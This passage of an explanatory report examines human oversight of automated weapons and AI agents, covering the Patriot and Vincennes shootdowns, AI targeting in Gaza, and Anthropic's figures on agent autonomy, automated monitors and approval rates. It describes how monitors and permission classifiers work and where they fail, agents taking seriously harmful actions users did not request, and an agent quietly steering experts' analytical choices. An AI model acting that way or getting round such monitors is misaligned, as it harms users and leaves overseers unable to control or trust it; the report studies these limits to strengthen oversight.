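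The board recommended more involvement and control by operators. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since its development, was less sure that this would help by itself. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blamed what he called undisciplined automation, or automating tasks without regard for how this affects the remaining operators. He also blamed training that drilled crews in routines but gave them too little practice at judging unclear situations. After the shootings, an Army general had asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by 1 minute of panic". Hawley answered, in effect, that a crew needs expertise to use that minute well and doesn't gain it by watching an automatic system.

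### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, could fire automatically, but that day it fired only after the captain, Will Rogers, gave permission.

The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Meanwhile, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Rogers had more than three times as long as the Patriot crew, and about 80 times the average take-over time in the driving studies.

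The crew made two crucial mistakes. They identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, apparently because an operator had linked it with a signal from a military aircraft at the same airport. Later, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although Aegis had recorded it climbing the whole time. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so people had to read the numbers from a small display and work out the trend while others shouted reports. The crew also sent several radio warnings and got no reply, which seemed to confirm the danger.

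Fogarty concluded that the equipment had worked as intended and that stress and fixation may have led the crew to distort the data without realising it. Once they expected an attack, they interpreted new information to fit that expectation. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, later wrote that he had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

This case is evidence against a simple rule such as "give operators three minutes". Rogers had three minutes and a correct altitude reading on board, and still reached the wrong conclusion. Three more minutes with the same reports might have made him more certain of it. A clear sign that the aircraft was climbing would have helped him more, as would someone assigned to argue that it was an airliner.

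In the Tornado and Vincennes cases, the crews were also wrong about the deadline. Both thought they had to fire before an attacker reached them, but no attacker was coming. Calculating a time margin in advance would mean assuming that the threat is real. Operators face a harder problem because they have to judge whether there is a threat while acting as though they have little time.

Patriot's nine successful engagements probably saved lives, and accident inquiries start from cases that went wrong, so neither accident proves that automatic defence does more harm than good. But human supervision of these weapons fell well short of what a person "on the loop" is supposed to provide, even though the person was formally in the loop in the Tornado and Vincennes cases.

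### Twenty seconds per target

Some targets are not attacking anyone when a military considers striking them. A military planning an air strike on a building, for example, usually has hours or days to decide, so any rush comes from the number of targets it wants to approve.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, an AI system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak, they said, it listed 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Often the only check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles. According to Abraham's sources, the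 army had sampled the results and knew that about 10% were wrong.

The Israeli military denied the main claims. It told *The Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it meets the legal definitions. The officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the military has been able to check the records. But their accounts were detailed and consistent, and because they admitted taking part, they had little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

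If the account is right, the army chose how much time to spend on each target. One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or roughly five weeks of full-time work. At half an hour each, the review would take one person nearly nine years, or a team of about 100 a month. An army with the money for the bombs could have paid for that team, or it could have approved fewer targets.

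Checking the target's sex also catches almost none of the errors that matter. If 10% of the names are wrong and nearly all the people wrongly named are men, a reviewer can do the check correctly and still approve nearly all of the wrong names. A longer review would help only if the reviewer looked at evidence the software had not used. Otherwise she would probably repeat its mistake.

The US has also pursued higher volumes of targeting decisions. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines battlefield data and uses AI to find possible targets. In exercises, about 20 people did targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 good decisions on targets in an hour, including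 decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. This figure is only illustrative, since some decisions are easy and the corps didn't report how long people spent on each.

Directive 3000.09 does little to govern software that finds possible targets, ranks them and shows them to an operator. Such software can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which doesn't need the senior review, as long as the operator still decides which targets to engage. A separate program that only produces lists may not count as a weapon at all, in which case the directive doesn't apply to it. Either way, the directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision and no limit on how many she may make in an hour, so approval fatigue is possible even in a system that fully complies.

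Militaries continued to move in this direction in 2026. In October, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials set deadlines for it two months later. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), campaigners say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few places, but such use has not been widespread. Public evidence on how long people spend reviewing AI-suggested targets remains thin, and much of it comes from anonymous accounts.

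### Control, judgement and speed

The British advocacy group Article 36 made "meaningful human control" a common phrase in this debate in 2013. The group started from the claims that nobody should use a weapon with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her to isn't really in control. In a 2016 paper, Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote that control requires predictable and reliable technology, a user with accurate information about the technology and the place where it will operate, a person who can judge and intervene in time, and someone who is accountable.

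On this view, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked meaningful control even though they fired the missile themselves. The officer with 20 seconds per target lacked it too.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has turned the idea into proposed rules. In 2021 it called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the types of target, how long and where they operate, and how many times they can fire, along with supervision that allows a person to intervene in time. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued in November, the ICRC again urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

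The US government has long preferred the term "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if she only pressed a button by reflex to approve what the weapon recommended. A commander might exercise a good deal of judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, place, time and kind of target. In 2019, Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how militaries plan air strikes, argued that looking only at the last person to press a button misses most of the human decisions, because pilots often attack targets that other people chose and checked days earlier.

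These positions differ less than they seem to. Article 36 and the US government both reject the idea that pressing a button by reflex is adequate human control, and the ICRC and Directive 3000.09 both rely on limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates. They differ on whether such limits are enough when nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated.

That depends on how quickly the situation changes. Suppose a commander checks an area, finds no civilians and releases a munition that will attack any vehicle there. Civilian vehicles enter at random, one an hour on average. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is:

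1 − e^(−t)

After five minutes the chance is 8%. After an hour it is 63%, and the commander's original judgement is probably out of date. On this road, a five-minute limit preserves most of that judgement's value, while an hour would be fine in open sea where a ship passes once a week. The limits have to reflect the place as well as the weapon, which is one reason the directive doesn't set a single figure. This also means outsiders can't tell whether a commander's limit was careful.

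Judgements made in advance can also be wrong. Before the war, somebody decided which flight paths Patriot would classify as an anti-radiation missile, and those criteria were too broad. The error applied to every battery that used them. A poor rule in the software can affect every shot until someone changes it, whereas an operator's poor decision affects only one.

Other writers think the argument over control will matter less because slower forces will lose. Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, argued in 2001 that weapons were becoming too fast, small and numerous for people to direct. In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked what the US would do if rivals let machines make lethal decisions and those decisions turned out to be faster, even if worse. A commander who insists on approving each shot against a large swarm of drones may be killed before approving them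 all. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force applies similar reasoning to its own administration. Its spokesperson said it won't accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

This argument is very strong for defence against missiles and drones, and even most supporters of a treaty would allow such defences under some conditions. It is much weaker for a list of people to bomb over the coming weeks, because waiting an extra half hour doesn't endanger the attacker. Speed can still matter if a target is about to move, but that applies to only some of the 37,000 targets.

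Speed on both sides can also be dangerous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer warned that two countries' autonomous weapons could react to each other and escalate before anyone understood why. They compared this to the flash crash of 2010, but in that case an exchange could pause trading, and no one has the power to pause two opposing armies. Each side could program its own weapons to stop and wait for human approval after unexpected fire, but this would be risky unless it trusted the other side to do the same.

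### The talks in Geneva and Shenzhen

Governments have debated these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

In a 2023 report, the group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accepted that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These measures limit exposure, but the report set no numerical limits. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the group's later draft text as a basis for negotiating an agreement, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

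A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was to decide whether to start those negotiations. In October the chair of one of its committees had proposed 15 days of talks in each of the next two years to produce a draft treaty. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding agreement, including states merely open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

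*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
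3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. At around two on Saturday morning, the draft called for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Russia had reportedly objected to both.

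The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted it.

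Existing law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions, whether a person or a machine aims the weapon. But those duties don't specify how long a person must look at a target or how soon she must be able to stop a weapon. A treaty could set these times, but the new mandate doesn't require states to include such a rule.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in the same week. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower understanding about major strikes, and notes that neither government has explained how it will work.

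The two leaders' public positions were further apart. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the city, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had used similar language at a meeting in September. China's account of it included the phrase "always under human control", as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*.

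A narrower precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is rare and only a few people in each country can make it, so it is fairly clear what compliance would mean. "Military decisions that use AI" could include thousands of choices a day, from an air-defence shot to the route of a supply truck. Taken literally, Bessent's version would rule out automatic defence against a saturation attack, which US policy expressly allows. If supervision counts as involvement, it would permit nearly everything both armies do now, including a 20-second review.

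## How long do AI agents now work without a person, and how much of that work is checked?

Armies rarely publish how long people spend on each decision, but a company that runs AI agents can log every action and count how often a person steps in. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published several sets of these figures.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two kinds of data. The first comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public interface (API) that other companies use to build Claude into their products. The researchers couldn't link these calls to one another. Privacy rules also kept them from reading the data, so Claude classified it.

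### From 45 seconds to 45 minutes

In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. At ten actions a minute, a 45-second turn contains seven or eight actions and a 45-minute turn contains 450.

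The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were only part of the cause, and that experienced users were also learning to trust the agent with bigger tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled around then, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined office work.

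Turn length is an imperfect measure of how long an agent works unsupervised. It overstates that time when a user approves each action, since one turn then contains many checkpoints. It can also understate that time, because the end of a turn is a checkpoint only if somebody looks at the work. If a user ignores the agent's messages until the evening, 50 turns may pass without a checkpoint.

Speed also distorts the measure. One of Anthropic's models has a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. In that mode, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would take 18 minutes but include just as many unchecked actions. An agent can also split its work among subagents, which are agents it starts and directs. Ten subagents working in parallel do 50 minutes of work in a five-minute turn. Counting actions between checks would avoid both problems.

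### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic thinks both trends occur because newcomers approve actions one at a time, and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

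That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone was supervising. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users who already had enough help to carry on alone. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share also holds for experienced users, they step in to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The interruption rate doesn't measure whether users interrupted in time, or how many other turns needed an interruption and didn't get one.

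Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, so the doubling is weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if people had checked the results.

Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. The company sells agents and would lose business if they became slower to use. Still, a reviewer with ten milliseconds per request couldn't assess each one, which supports the same conclusion, at least for fast agents. How well people catch errors when they do approve each action is a separate question.

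### Less involvement in harder tasks

On the public interface, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests the figure is lower for complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because these tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

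The true shares of actions with a person involved are probably lower. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, it was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes counted a person when there was none. For example, an agent that moderates a chat handles messages from people who aren't supervising it. However, a customer may review the finished work in a way that Anthropic can't see. About a third of the actions on complex tasks had nobody visibly involved, and these are presumably the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

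Only 0.8% of the actions (one in 125) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that takes ten actions a minute would take an irreversible one about every 12 minutes, if they were evenly spread. A person who approved only those could keep up with several agents, whereas approving every action would take up her whole day. But Claude identified the irreversible actions after they were taken, and this arrangement requires software that recognises them beforehand. If the software misclassifies a permanent deletion as routine, the deletion will go ahead without a person's approval.

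The sample also gives more weight to agents that make more calls, so an agent that edits files 500 times is 500 times as likely to appear as one that issues a single refund. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and software is unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it.

Claude's risk ratings are even rougher. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated retrieving patients' medical records 4.4 on average and autonomous cryptocurrency trading 2.2. It had no fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Many of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests.

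Evidence from other companies' agents points to fairly short runs. Anthropic notes that a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. In the survey of 86 deployed systems mentioned earlier, 68% ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. If Claude Code takes ten actions a minute, its median turn is close to that, at seven or eight actions. But a survey of systems counts a small internal tool and a service with a million users equally, so it can't show what share of all agent actions people check.

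### Why a 16-hour time horizon isn't a 16-hour run

News reports often say models can "work for" many hours. These figures are usually time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they refer to how long a task takes a human. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers and timed them. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took them about eight hours.

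By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours when Anthropic wrote its February study. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The model might finish a 16-hour task in one hour or in five, and only that running time counts towards unsupervised duration.

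Anthropic compares METR's five-hour figure with its own 99.9th percentile turn, then about 42 minutes, and concludes that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle. It also says that the two figures aren't directly comparable, which seems the better reading because METR's tests have no real-world consequences and its headline figure allows the model to fail half the time. That failure rate would be too high for unsupervised work such as paying invoices. The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing METR, that the most advanced model at the time of writing had an 80% success rate on tasks that take expert human programmers an hour and ten minutes.

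The time horizon matters to the person who checks the result, because longer tasks take longer to review. If a review takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, a 16-hour task needs 96 minutes of review, however quickly the agent finishes it. A reviewer who still has only 20 minutes will have to skip most of the work.

### Agents that stop to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic lists the most common reasons for both the stops and the interruptions.

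| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
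| To get approval before an action | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

A stop like this is a checkpoint that works even if nobody is watching. If the agent sends a question and waits, exposure doesn't grow, even if the user takes an hour to answer. The check also happens while a choice is still open. A user who picks between two database designs before the agent builds either one avoids the late review that Reichel and colleagues warn about.

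But an agent can ask only about problems it recognises, so one that is confidently wrong has no reason to stop. In most of the failed runs described earlier, the record contained evidence of the error, but no agent acted on it.

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Some of the stops may also result from Plan Mode, a feature in which the agent proposes a plan before it starts. Claude asks more often on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but this doesn't show that its questions are well timed. To test that, researchers would have to compare how often an agent stopped just before a mistake with how often it went ahead and made one. Until then, an agent's questions are useful alongside fixed permissions but can't adequately replace them. Only 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval, and a firm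 that wants a person to approve every bank transfer shouldn't let the agent decide when to ask.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that in August 2026 the company's interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary from a Korean developer community. These ratios leave out agents that run entirely on their own. With those included, agents passed employees in total hours in March, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.

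An employee who spent the whole day watching her agents could therefore give each hour of their work ten minutes of attention, or about three minutes in the research organisation. She also has other work to do, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write.

This doesn't mean each agent runs longer than in February. Ten agents working for six minutes each add up to the same number of agent hours as one working for an hour, but the single agent's last action comes much longer after its instructions. The study is evidence that people have more agent work to supervise, and it fits the earlier warnings about how many agents one person can run. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's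 description of the job.

Despite these long hours, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input. But this figure includes the hours when people have gone home, as Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. An agent that asks a question at six in the evening and gets an answer at nine the next morning has waited 15 hours, even though nobody was too busy to reply.

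Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that they never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. For oversight, the danger comes from trying to eliminate the time agents spend waiting for an answer. If a manager tells the agents to use their best guess whenever nobody answers within five minutes, they spend less time idle but work longer without a human check. An agent that asked at six in the evening could act on a bad guess for almost 15 hours before anyone returned.

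Anthropic's employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as managing agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions in six months. Few other workplaces could do the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that in most workplaces, users bear almost all the responsibility for oversight but have almost none of the tools they need.

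PyTorchKR reports that engineers in the workforce study deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. But engineers can reverse only the mistakes they notice. If they read agents' code less carefully because there is so much more of it, more errors could get through without raising the rate of deletions and reversals.

### Who checks 30,000 agents?

People can't read all of the work AI agents do, so Anthropic relies mainly on automated monitors, as it described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026). Wheatley (2026) writes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one reason to measure oversight is that agents now hand dozens of separate tasks to subagents.

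The figures for August appear in PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean summary:

- About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on the most-used internal platform alone.
- Monitors covered 100% of the agents' actions.
- They blocked 0.002% of actions, or one in 50,000.
- People carried out about 50 reviews a week.

Every action is checked by something, but almost none are checked by a person. If 30,000 agents were active around the clock, they would run for about 5 million hours a week, with one human review per 100,000 hours.

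People can't be reviewing most of the blocked actions either, unless the agents do very little. If each agent acted only once every ten minutes, the 30,000 agents would take about 30 million actions a week, and the monitors would block about 600 of them. Fifty reviews would cover at most one block in 12. At a more realistic pace of one action a minute, the same 50 reviews would cover less than one in 100.

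These reviews are separate from employees' ordinary supervision of their own agents. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development work in August and at least collaborating in more than 90%. It rated none as fully autonomous. So someone is responsible for each project, but that person may see only a small part of what the agents do.

How soon the checks happen matters as much as how many there are. A block stops an action before it does harm, so it needs no human reaction time. For everything the monitor lets through, the time margin depends on how quickly a person looks at a suspicious case. Anthropic measures this as "review latency", but PyTorchKR's table of results contains no value for it. It can't be worked out from the other figures, because fifty reviews a week could mean that someone responds to each alert within a minute or goes through them all at the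 end of the week.

The block rate is also hard to interpret by itself. A rate of one in 50,000 could mean that the agents almost never try anything harmful, or that the monitors miss most of the harmful actions. PyTorchKR explains that, to tell which, outsiders would need to know how many known cases of misbehaviour the monitors detect, and independent testers would have to try to get past the monitors. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff to verify the figures.

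There is a good case for having software do most of the monitoring of AI agents. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can monitor agents all the time, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with human researchers. Agents also leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. But they produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour, all of which need review. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a company needs and what it achieves the "oversight gap". By their definition, monitoring every action doesn't close the gap unless the company also understands the work and can use that understanding to control it. They recommend reviewing past work to measure how effective oversight was, and expect this to take more effort than any of their other oversight measurements.

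The monitors are often language models that read an agent's actions, the reasoning it writes out before acting, or both. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on how well this works in the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. That is a serious problem for a system with 50 human reviews a week. If people review only what the monitors flag, they won't see an action that a monitor wrongly passes until somebody notices the damage.

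## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch its mistakes?

An agent that needs approval before every action can do nothing until a person agrees. This is the strictest kind of oversight, with zero exposure, only if the person refuses the harmful requests. There are now some measurements of how often people do this with coding agents.

### Approving 97% of requests

Claude Code users accepted 93% of the permission prompts they saw, according to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

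A high approval rate doesn't prove approval fatigue. If 999 of every 1,000 commands are safe, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99%. Determining whether reviewers are paying attention or approving out of habit requires knowing which requests were bad.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the difference must be preference, since users may reject a harmless plan simply because they don't want it. But people evidently read plans. A plan describes the work in terms the user knows, while a command is often technical shorthand that arrives while she is busy with something else.

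By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. A firm that requires approval for everything may therefore have less oversight than one that rarely requires it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which it released as a preview on 24 March and to all users in July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). A language-model classifier checks actions before they run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

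Before the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

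Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 5% of the commands that auto mode wrongly let through.

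They also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose the bookkeeper has to approve every payment and her agent keeps producing duplicates. If she has a 17% chance of refusing each one, she approves about five on average before her first refusal. At 5%, she approves 19. The real number could be higher, because someone who has approved ten duplicates may start to think they are normal.

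Fatigue during the session explains only part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, so showing them fewer prompts would not have been enough to make them good reviewers.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers were not working on their own code. A developer who might lose a week of her own work has a much stronger reason to read a command that deletes files, and she knows which files matter. People in a paid study may also assume, correctly in this case, that nothing in it can do real harm. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for careful developers on their own projects, but nobody has measured by how much.

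The announcement doesn't define "clearly dangerous" or list the commands. If the commands resembled the irreversible and destructive actions that Anthropic built the classifier to block, the test favoured the classifier. The announcement also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked faster from the start.

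A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100%. The trial results don't include a false-alarm rate, but in March the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so auto mode didn't get its 89% catch rate by refusing everything.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. In the same announcement, it advertises that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose the comparison and published it to justify a decision about its own product.

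It also offers weaker evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the sessions. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so it can't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

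Even after these deductions, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large. The testers would have had to score more than six times as high on their own projects to match the classifier.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

A developer clicking through prompts is in a hurry, but people also defer to agents when they have time to think and the decision is supposed to be theirs. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that in expert work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions.

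Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each used Claude Code to study an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*: whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, which of two methods to use for comparing farms, whether to cover all members or only enrolled farms, and whether to weight farms by how much they produce.

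For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly for that answer, without distorting the data, and switch if the data clearly supported the other one.

A coin flip set the agent's side on each of the four analytical choices, and participants went with that side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's preference had less effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips alone were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Whoever influences the intermediate choices can apparently influence much of the conclusion without arguing for it.

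When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If an organisation asks its reviewers how much they relied on AI, their answers could be sincere but badly wrong.

Both answers in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. The 86% measures how far the person's approval was an independent judgement, which a second signature is supposed to provide. It can't be compared with the 13.6%, because it isn't a rate of missed mistakes.

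KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, describes its limits. The researchers told the agent to take a side and used a single task with artificial data. Participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. An agent that isn't told to take a side may push less, but it is hardly neutral. Without instructions, this agent picked the same five answers in 91% of runs.

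People also had good reason to trust the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. People who rely on an agent for calculations it does better than they do may find it hard to stop relying on it when a question has no right answer.

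### Why more time may not be enough

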